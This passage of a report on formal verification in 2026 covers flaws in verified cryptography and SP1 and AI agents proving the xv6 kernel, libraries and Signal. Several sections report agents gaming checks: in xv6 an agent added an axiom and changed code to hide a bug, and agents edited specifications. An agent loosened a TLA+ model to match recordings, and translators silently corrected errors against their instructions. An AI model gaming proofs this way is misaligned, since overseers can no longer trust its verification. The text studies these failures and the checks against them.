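Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes another of the nine, in hpke-rs. The library numbers the messages in a session, and using the same number twice can expose their contents. The library stored the number in 32 bits but checked it against a limit of about 2⁹⁶, which a 32-bit number can never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would silently return to zero.

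The errors in the specifications are more surprising. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 and later expands them again. Expanding a d-bit number x means multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor before it divides. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. The F\* specification used 1,664 for expansion as well:

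```
correct:        (3329 * x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329 * x + 1664)    / 2^d
```

For d = 1 and x = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports that the Rust code had the right formula. A proof that the code matched the specification should therefore have failed, but by default the build accepted the relevant files without checking their proofs. The same setting hid a false lemma, which stated that a function producing 12-bit numbers produced only single bits. Cryspen's status page listed the file with the lemma as fully verified.

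Bhargavan had written on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In a narrow sense this is still true, because in these cases the code that users ran was correct, but those users had been relying on proofs that nobody had checked. He also argued that libcrux is an early version, that its documentation lists what has a proof, and that testing remains essential for the rest. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), an advisory from the same day, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs fixed. Cryspen now promises a security notice with every release that fixes a bug.

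Kobeissi has a commercial interest in these findings, because his firm sells audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. But the errors are easy to confirm, and Cryspen itself later issued notices for problems he had reported. He found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differed considerably in how they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

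More labour would fix most of these problems, as it would the unproved code around CompCert. Someone has to finish the proofs and rerun them after every change. The wrong rounding constant is an error in the specification, but running the specification on a few known examples would have exposed it. Microsoft tests its Lean specifications this way, using official test data.

### SP1: 62 instructions announced, 51 proved

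SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, is a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct, so others can check the result without repeating the work. Developers of blockchains such as Ethereum want to use such machines, but a bug could let someone prove a false result.

SP1 records each step of a program's run as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced Lean proofs for 62 instructions of the RISC-V processor design. Each theorem was supposed to establish soundness, meaning that any row satisfying the equations describes a step a real RISC-V processor could take. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) compares the announcement with the proofs.

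The bug was in JALR, an instruction that jumps to another part of the program. JALR adds an offset to an address and sets the last bit of the sum to zero. With an address of 1,000 and an offset of 5, the sum is 1,005, so the processor should jump to 1,004. SP1 didn't set the last bit to zero. It crashed because it required the jump address to be a multiple of 4, and 1,005 isn't. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the mistake.

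The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover this case. Soundness also concerns only the runs that SP1 accepts, so the theorem, like CompCert's, would hold even if SP1 rejected every program. This bug could stop SP1 from proving an honest run, but it couldn't be used to prove a false one. Succinct fixed the bug in the next release.

After this discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and assess whether the assumptions were reasonable. One theorem correctly assumed that a certain number was 1, but a copying error made it also assume that the number was 0. No row can satisfy both, so the theorem was true but established nothing. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte. Some proofs were unfinished, and three instructions had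 no theorem at all.

Gunton concludes that 51 of the 62 instructions have complete, correct proofs. They cover 40 of the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, but only 7 of the 10 that control the order of execution and 4 of the 11 that access memory. The instruction with the contradictory assumptions was correct, and easy to prove once someone removed the extra line. A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem's assumptions make sense, so someone still has to, and AI can help with that too.

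### What other software lacks

Cryptography shows that proof can succeed commercially even when people do most of the work. But it has unusual advantages, including families of nearly identical programs, which most business software lacks. Fiat-Crypto can reuse one argument for 80 moduli because the programs differ mainly in a few numbers. In Project Everest, about 40,000 lines of source covered 59 variants of a protocol for agreeing on keys.

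Ready-made specifications also run out quickly. When the Everest team moved on to parts of Windows that follow no public standard, Ahman and colleagues found that it could take substantial effort to work out what the existing code was supposed to do. That work remains even when proofs take less effort to write. At Microsoft, AI agents now write proofs and repair them after code changes, while people concentrate on reviewing the specifications and the main theorems.

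The methods transfer best when the property is narrow and the component has a clear boundary. Everest's tool EverParse turns a description of a message format into verified C code that reads messages in that format and rejects malformed ones. Since 2021, this code has checked the outer headers of every network message entering or leaving the virtual networks of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This protects the host from malformed headers, but the much larger system that acts on the messages has no comparable proof.

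## How AI agents write proofs, and what they verified in 2026

AI agents are unusually well suited to writing proofs because software can check every attempt, and a wrong proof doesn't pass just because it sounds plausible. In 2026 agents moved from filling gaps in existing proofs to proving whole programs correct, including an operating system kernel, test programs for 123 open-source libraries, and encryption code from the Signal messenger. People still chose the theorems, and in the kernel project, the most fully documented, they also had to design much of the proof.

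### Propose, check, revise

An agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. To prove a theorem, it writes a proof in a file and runs the proof assistant to check it. If the proof fails, the proof assistant reports which step it rejected and often what remains to be proved. The agent uses this message to revise the proof, then checks it again.

Suppose an agent must prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n, and that two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its attempts might go like this:

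```
attempt                        result
true by definition             rejected: cannot simplify 0 + n
use the lemma "zero_plus"      rejected: no such lemma
induction on n                 accepted
```

The definition alone doesn't prove that 0 + n = n, because its rules apply only when the number on the right is 0 or has the form m + 1, and n could be either. The agent made up the lemma. Induction works. When n is 0, the rule n + 0 = n gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the claim holds for n, the other rule turns 0 + (n + 1) into (0 + n) + 1, which equals n + 1.

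Language models often invent facts, but if an agent cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the checker rejects the proof. If the agent writes the missing lemma itself, it has to prove that too, which it can't do if the lemma is false. The checker examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how the agent found it.

This protection covers only the steps of the proof. An agent can still add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or change the program or the theorem. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), a report on the xv6 kernel proof, describes an agent that got stuck on a function for creating files. The function had a bug that the agent hadn't noticed. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem. Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the team used a program to produce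 this list continuously. A changed theorem is harder to catch, because someone has to compare it with what they meant to prove.

Checking also adds time to every round of the loop. Some xv6 proof files took several minutes to check, so the team built a tool that reuses the checking already done up to the first changed line. The agents shared written notes on designs, working methods and failed approaches, so a new agent could start where another had stopped.

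### From single lemmas to whole theories

Researchers first tested models on lemmas from the seL4 proof that people had already proved. They gave a model the statement of each lemma and counted how often it found a proof that Isabelle accepted. GPT-4 proved about 20% of the lemmas. AutoReal, a later system built for such proofs, proved 341 of 660 (51.67%). Stepwise, another system tested on such proofs, searches for a proof one step at a time instead of writing it all at once.

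These tests left out much of the work that went into verifying seL4. People had already found true and useful statements to prove, and had proved the lemmas leading up to them. They had also worked out the invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the design proof. seL4's proofs are public, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

General-purpose agents then took on longer pieces of work. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". By the summer of 2026, agents needed less supervision. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics, a field he knew little about. He pointed it to the article, connected it to a tool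 that gave it a live view of Isabelle, and mostly encouraged it to keep going. A stronger model worked until it reached its usage limit, then a weaker one continued from its notes and plans. After three weeks he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines, though he says he cannot judge the mathematics himself.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports another, far longer mathematical proof, which Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Andrew Wiles's original proof, although Wiles could cite earlier mathematics that a formal proof has to include. A reader can easily check that Claude proved the right theorem, because its statement fits on one line. The equivalent statement for an operating system takes thousands of lines,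 which makes it harder to check.

### xv6: proving a kernel nobody designed for proof

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly include things that seL4 leaves to other programs, such as a file system and a disk driver. Several processor cores can run the kernel at once, and interrupts can arrive while it works. The seL4 team kept its kernel simple in both respects to make the proof manageable, but xv6's programmers didn't have a proof in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, fixed the bugs they found and removed some debugging features, but otherwise left the kernel almost unchanged.

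Their main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. If the user saves a word in a file and the power then fails, searching the file after a restart must still find the word. The theorem covers several commands and many ways of combining them. It doesn't cover the output after a user overwrites the command shell with junk, but the kernel's own invariants hold even then.

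To print two words correctly, the kernel has to start a process, load a program from disk, give it memory and return control to the shell, possibly while other cores are busy. The proof covers all of this for the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the original disk image. It assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer with eight cores, a disk and a console, in which the power can fail between any two steps. The processor part of the model comes from Sail, a language for describing processors, in which RISC-V International maintains an official model.

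### Reasoning about one core at a time

The cores and the disk act at the same time, and their steps can interleave in far too many ways to examine one by one. The MIT team used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain registers and memory locations. Code may change a location only if its part of the proof owns it, and no two parts can own the same location at the same time.

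The paper's example adds 1 to a counter that all cores share:

```
acquire(lock)
count = count + 1
release(lock)
```

The middle line can compile to separate load, add and store instructions. Without the lock, two cores could both load 5 and both store 6, so the counter would increase by one instead of two.

The lock is a word in memory that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. Its invariant is that the lock owns the counter whenever the word is 0. To acquire the lock, a core writes 1 into the word and reads the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so this core tries again. If it was 0, ownership of the counter passes to this core's proof, which can then treat the addition as if no other core existed. Releasing the lock returns ownership to the lock.

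So the team proves each function separately, then uses a final theorem to combine the results into a statement about all the cores running together. The 102 days included building this framework, called MachCSL.

### What the proof found, and what testing found

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. Some surfaced when a proof couldn't show that the code owned the data it was changing. For example, xv6 has a separate lock for the field that records each process's parent. One function changed this field while holding a different lock, so its proof couldn't continue.

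Another bug had survived because the developers had tested the kernel only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. A RISC-V processor can either record which pages of memory a program has used or interrupt the kernel so that the kernel can record them. According to the RISC-V specification, a machine starts in the mode that interrupts the kernel, but xv6 couldn't handle these interrupts. The emulator starts in the recording mode by default, so every test passed. The proof exposed the bug because it was based on the specification.

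The proof also exposed a bug in the official processor model that let one core restore a memory mapping another core had just removed. The model's developers confirmed the bug.

Testing caught errors in the hardware model that the proof could not. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small tests to compare their model with the emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests strictly in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. The original memory model also failed to allow for delays before one core sees another's writes. Until the team corrected the model and repaired the proof, the theorem held only for an idealized machine.

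The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. The team ran xv6 on the emulator to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out information leaks between processes, which seL4's confidentiality proof addresses. Finally, it assumes a stricter ordering of memory writes across cores than the RISC-V standard requires, so a chip that follows the standard could still behave in ways the proof doesn't cover.

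### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The xv6 team had to work out a specification for its kernel. Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem found ready-made specifications for existing software in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. The test fails if the program crashes, misuses memory or violates one of its own assertions.

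The project turned these tests into theorems:

```
fuzz test:  run the program on each input the fuzzer tries
            and watch for a failure

theorem:    for every input smaller than 64 MB,
            the program exits normally without a failure
```

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could test them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved no-crash theorems covering these inputs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

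Trying to prove a theorem about a program can also reveal inputs for which the theorem is false. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the number in the hundreds and says Claude also prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OSS-Fuzz had already tested the affected libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that the proofs reached cases the fuzzers had missed.

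A ready-made specification requires little of the software. An image library that turned every picture black would satisfy the theorem as long as it never crashed. The theorem also covers only the code that a test can reach, and only as the test uses it. An application that calls the library's functions in a different order could still crash it.

OpenNET reports that the project went further in one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. This proof is much closer to functional correctness, and it was possible because the standard already described what the code should do.

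Anthropic lists 15 authors for the work, including Zeldovich from the xv6 project, so the two results are not fully independent evidence of what teams can do with agents. Both also depended on people with unusual expertise in proving systems software.

### Signal's encryption, down to the instructions

Google DeepMind announced a third large system proof on 10 November 2026. Its agents, called AlphaProof Code, proved core cryptographic protections in Signal down to the machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). This is a stronger property than the absence of crashes, because a messaging program could pass every crash test while sending every message unencrypted.

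EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind's theorem covers only a harness, a small program built to exercise part of Signal's code. The harness sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. It doesn't include all of libsignal, the library behind the messenger, so the theorem doesn't cover group chats, for example. Like other proofs of cryptographic security, the proof also assumes that certain computational problems are hard to solve.

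*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that verifying the Signal harness took four weeks. Experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base. Project Everest couldn't finish verifying TLS in five years, and although TLS is larger than the Signal harness, four weeks is still very fast.

DeepMind also tested its own specification. It restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed in a separate copy of the code, and in each case the system proved that the copy was insecure. This check is useful because a theorem that was too weak might still be true of the faulty code. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

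DeepMind's summary gives the size of the proof as over three million lines of Lean, but EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million.

### What a simpler machine leaves out

The xv6 and fuzz-test projects both used RISC-V, which has a simpler instruction set than the x86 processors in most servers and many laptops. This was natural for xv6 because the kernel already runs on RISC-V. But most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors, as Anthropic notes, and use them with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The library proofs used musl, a smaller and simpler C library.

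The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 set out to prove programs on the more common platform. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives a good sense of the difference. Both C libraries have a function, strcmp, that compares two pieces of text. This is what it looks like after compilation:

| Version of strcmp | Instructions | Jumps | Return points |
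|---|---|---|---|
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc on x86 | 316 | 45 | 12 |

The short version compares one character at a time. The long version uses special instructions to compare many at once, which is much faster on long texts. It may therefore load bytes beyond the end of a text, which can crash the program if it isn't allowed to read that memory. The proof has to show that the function avoids this for every possible position of the text in memory, and also has to cover instructions that the RISC-V version never needs.

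Even a simple program runs this code, because glibc calls strcmp during startup, before the program's main function runs. Leip says that a plain C program on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before main as it does with musl on RISC-V.

Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and published their first proof about six weeks later. It covers every run of one x86 program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes nobody had published a proof like it for a program using glibc.

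The assumptions are strict. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, because glibc uses different versions of its functions on different processors. Linux must provide the memory the program requests, and no other program may interfere. The theorem also doesn't rule out the program getting stuck or crashing before it reaches main. The model covers only programs that do one thing at a time and have all their library code built in, but most Linux programs load glibc separately when they start.

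Proving a program correct on RISC-V also provides some evidence that it is correct on x86. If the source code has no path that overruns a buffer on one machine, it probably has none on the other. But the two compiled programs contain different instructions and use different library code, so the theorem about one doesn't apply to the other. Someone has to model each platform and prove the programs again. AI can do much of this work, but people still need to confirm that each platform's model matches the processor.

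### Why the proofs got longer as the work got shorter

seL4's proof had 23 lines for each line of C and took half a person-day per line, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. xv6 has 240 lines of Rocq for each line of source. By the usual measure, the agents did ten times worse, but the number depends heavily on what one counts as proof:

| Lines of Rocq counted for xv6 | Lines | Per line of kernel source |
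|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Written by agents | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Written by agents about the kernel itself | 724,667 | 109 |
| Proofs of the kernel's functions | 445,970 | 67 |

The total includes 331,166 lines that ordinary tools generated, such as the processor model and the compiled kernel written out in Rocq's language. It also includes hundreds of thousands of lines about RISC-V in general and about the programs that run on the kernel, and another project could reuse some of those lines.

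Even the lowest figure is nearly three times seL4's. One reason is that the proof is about machine code, in which a single line of C can become many instructions. Each instruction has to be fetched from memory, involves address translation and may be interrupted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that a proof at this level would be too tedious for people to write by hand. Agents made it practical, and as a result nobody has to trust the compiler. The other two large projects also extended their proofs to machine instructions, so all three teams used some of the agents' labour to make the trusted base smaller.

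Agents also have little reason to be brief. People usually write a short command that makes the proof assistant search for the details. In the xv6 project, agents often replaced these commands with the full details, because the longer version was faster to check. People don't need to read such a proof, though they would find it tedious to write and maintain.

The MIT team's proof was also much longer than necessary. After finishing it, the team had an agent translate it from Rocq to Lean. The Lean version proved the same theorems about the same kernel, but it was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check. The translation therefore roughly halved the ratio of proof to code.

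Comparing lines of proof with machine instructions avoids some of these problems. xv6 compiles to 8,725 instructions, which gives 183 lines of proof per instruction, or 83 counting only the lines about the kernel. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a fuzz-test program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. This difference is expected, because proving that a program never crashes is easier than proving what a concurrent kernel does. The published figures for Signal don't support a similar calculation.

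The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. The prompts totaled about 160,000 words, or 24 for each line of the kernel. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, counting parallel sessions separately. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the team also rented several computers.

The agents also kept the proof up to date. The team changed and recompiled the kernel 26 times, and each time addresses moved throughout the program and many proofs broke. An agent typically needed 35 minutes and two prompts to repair everything. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours, after the team added a new check that changed what the kernel was supposed to do. On seL4, people needed two or three days to prove even small optimisations.

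The lines that define a theorem matter more to a reader deciding what to trust than the length of its proof. xv6's theorem about the console depends on 4,627 lines of the team's own definitions, plus 21,212 lines of the official processor model, which many other people use. Rocq checks the rest, though readers also have to trust Rocq and a few small tools. The 85,030 lines that specify individual kernel functions don't have to be right for the final theorem to hold, because any mistakes there that matter would make the proof fail.

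### Where the agents needed people

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions because proofs now take less effort. The xv6 record supports this. Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification and the rules for shared data were settled, but they were much worse at deciding what those specifications and rules should be.

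For example, the file system stores each file in numbered blocks on disk and uses other blocks to record where the file's contents are and which blocks are free. The agents wrote specifications in terms of the raw contents of all these blocks. A specification for adding a word to a file would then have to describe every affected byte, and the proof of the next function would have to work through that description again. The agents got stuck. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first, so that the specification could describe just the file's new contents, and the agents then finished the proofs.

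Concurrency was another weakness. In the counter example, someone has to decide that the lock owns the counter and when that ownership is transferred. A real kernel needs hundreds of such decisions, and they have to be consistent with one another. The researchers had to make many of them themselves.

An agent with a poor plan often kept adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof, sometimes for days. One agent did this while trying to prove that ordinary programs cannot corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions they contain. It started writing separate theorems about all the instructions a program might run and everything its memory might contain.

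The proof that eventually worked uses one invariant, which describes everything an ordinary program can access without specifying the contents. After each processor step, either the program is still running and the invariant still holds, or the processor has handed control to the kernel at the right place. Induction extends this to programs of any length. The proof must still cover each instruction, but the invariant gives every case the same small goal.

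Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame themselves for part of the problem, writing that in every spiral they hadn't fully understood what they were asking for. They would stop the agent, throw away its work and start again with a more precise goal based on what they had learned from the failure. Three of the hardest problems took three attempts each. They also began testing specifications they weren't sure about by asking an agent to prove them and looking at where it got stuck, which would have been far too expensive with human labour.

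Other agents could sometimes do the reviewing. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the part of the kernel that keeps recently used disk blocks in memory. Telling it to step back didn't help. The researchers then had two more agents criticise the plan. The three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and each round exposed new problems. The original agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

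The choice of model mattered too. The team gave large, loosely defined tasks to its strongest model, which planned the work and handed well-defined pieces to weaker ones. The strongest model was good at keeping specifications meaningful and projects on course. This suggests that some of these weaknesses will shrink as models improve, though no improvement can remove undecidability. But one team's experience with one family of models is limited evidence about how quickly the weaknesses will shrink.

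Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. The team then gave each specification its own file, which made it clearer what agents should not change. Agents also had more trouble revising existing proofs than writing new ones, because they tended to return to the old design.

The most worrying case came near the end, when the researchers asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was incomplete. The theorem assumed that the machine got a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, so it didn't establish whether the user's files would survive. Rocq had accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, but the researchers hadn't read that far.

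## Writing the specification

Rocq correctly accepted the proof about power failures in xv6, because the theorem did follow from its assumptions. But a proof checker cannot check whether those assumptions are sensible. Tolmach and Klaus separate two questions it leaves open, whether the mathematical model matches the real program and whether the theorem matches what people want. When an AI agent writes the model, the theorem and the proof, either mismatch can go unnoticed.

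### How a true theorem can be useless

The sorting function from Heiser's argument about proof size is a good example. Suppose its specification only requires ascending order:

```
for all positions i < j in the output:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

Amster, Baker and colleagues point out in *claimcheck* (2026) that a program can satisfy this condition by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds and the verifier accepts the program. For the input [3, 1, 3], the condition also allows [7] and [1, 3]. Heiser's full specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists, which leaves only [1, 3, 3]. A correct sorting program satisfies the weak specification too, so the missing requirement does no harm until somebody writes a wrong program and the verifier accepts it.

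Putting "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order can also make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning there is one point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. A careless translation into Lean states that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any such function because x can be y itself.

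A theorem can also be useless because its assumptions are impossible. One example comes from autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary language or code into formal statements. Some researchers use it to check an AI model's reasoning, by translating each step into Lean and seeing whether a prover can prove it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested this with deliberate errors. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. They changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained for such translations. It produced this:

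```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None of them equals 5, so the assumption h can never hold. An "if … then" statement is false only if the "if" part can be true while the "then" part is false, so this one is true, and Lean can prove that the answer is 51. If x is a real number, the assumption holds when x is about 1.465, and the theorem is false. When Kimina received the correct step, with 45, it did make x a real number.

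Cornish and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and had a language model introduce an error into each one. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If a step with an error became provable, the translator had corrected it. All four models trained specially for translation did this often. On the three harder sets of problems, the one that was best at translating correct steps did it most often. The four general-purpose models did it much less. However, a translator could get a perfect score without preserving the content of any step, by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1.

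Silent correction is probably a side effect of training models to produce Lean that works. Error messages can also cause it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalises students' proofs. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions no longer matched and Lean rejected the translation. The system then fixed the student's mistake to make the translation compile, although it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

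### Does the model match the code?

Engineers often describe large systems in TLA+, a language in which a model consists of possible states and the steps between them. A tool called a model checker searches those states for one that violates an invariant. It examines only the model, so the result may not apply to the real code if that code behaves differently.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* describes asking Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers use a published method called Raft to agree with each other. Claude's model had valid syntax and the model checker could run it, but it was essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix, with very little about etcd.

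SysMoBench (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this problem. An AI receives the source code of eleven real systems and writes a TLA+ model of each. The systems range from a simple lock to the 5,360 lines of leader-election code in the coordination service ZooKeeper. Automatic checks test whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs without errors, conforms to the code and satisfies the system's invariants. To check conformance, the researchers record the real system as it runs and split the record into single steps, each with the state before and after. The TLA+ model should allow the same state changes.

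In a 2026 rerun, the latest leading models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on locks and badly on large distributed systems. In ZooKeeper's election, for example, when a server changes its vote in a new round, the code overwrites the old vote. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. It also left out states that the real system always enters. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message, but in Sonnet's specification the server could not process it.

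One remedy is to have an ordinary program translate the code into a formal model using fixed rules. Tolmach and Klaus point out that fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas fixing one AI translation doesn't improve the next. Proving the translator correct is also possible, but it is a large project and still relies on a definition of the programming language.

Differential testing takes less work. Engineers turn the model into a program, run it and the original code on the same generated inputs, and compare the results. This catches some translation errors, but only on the inputs tested. Neither remedy is enough when the model is deliberately simpler than the code, as it usually is for a protocol. Someone must then also show that the code refines the model, a step that AI translation tends to omit.

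AI agents can do much of this work if the checks are hard to cheat. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that writes TLA+ models and compares them with recordings of the real code. When a recording didn't match, agents sometimes made the model too permissive. One agent changed a model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log when it received new entries. The recording then matched, but in the model a delayed message could delete entries that the servers had already agreed on. Specula therefore also checks the model against invariants, which exposed the mistake.

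According to SIGOPS, Specula gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the current SysMoBench tasks. The 46% average therefore fairly measures only what models do without this kind of process. The recordings remain a weakness because they cover only the code that ran. In one SysMoBench run, a lock operation never occurred in the recording, so there was nothing to compare.

### Does the theorem match what people want?

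Even a specification for binary search can be wrong in several ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives four faulty specifications for a version of the task that asks for the first position of a key in a sorted array, or −1 if the key is missing. The last column shows what would happen if someone tried to prove a correct binary search against each one.

| Fault | Example | Proof of a correct program |
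|---|---|---|
| Requires every element to be larger than the one before | Excludes the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Succeeds, but doesn't cover arrays with repeats |
| Doesn't require the array to be sorted | Allows [3, 2, 3] | Fails |
| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | Rejects the right answer when 24 is missing | Fails |
| Accepts any position that holds the key | Accepts position 3 for the key 20, though the first is position 1 | Succeeds, but a wrong program could pass too |

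The faults in the first and last rows are more dangerous because they don't make a proof fail, and a failed proof at least prompts someone to look at the specification.

The study used 581 harder tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. AI agents had to write preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers made these specifications executable and ran them on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants invent to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

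These models could often solve the underlying problem even when they specified it incorrectly. Of 187 problems for which Codex wrote a faulty specification, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. It had particular trouble ruling things out. About 77% of its specifications accepted everything they should have, but only 58% also rejected everything they should have. Codex was also an unreliable reviewer, approving 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written.

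In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap for mathematics. They had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Lean compiled 87.2% of the translations, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, which come from an earlier version of the paper.) Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and at least two of them confirmed 54 as errors.

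One of these errors came from a convention in Lean's library. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. When a matrix has no inverse, the library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation, but doesn't contain the identity. Each symbol looks right, so a reader would have to know the convention to spot the mistake.

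Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by an average of 49 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain came from translations that the judges rejected.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own. All three models had no tools and one attempt per statement. An AI review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four translation errors and attributed the rest to the judge or to flaws in the textbook statements, so most of the remaining gap on this test seems to come from the judge. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the newer models may have seen the textbooks, which are public, in training.

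### Checking a specification

The simplest way to check a specification is to run it on examples. Many specifications can't be run directly, because they contain conditions such as "no shorter route exists". In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair each such specification with a version that a computer can run, and prove in Lean that the two agree. The test results can then also be used to train a model. This training raised the share of their test problems that a 27-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than any frontier model they tried.

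The proofs of agreement exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had already passed tests and review by AI judges. But two versions can agree and both be wrong. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems and found nine in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

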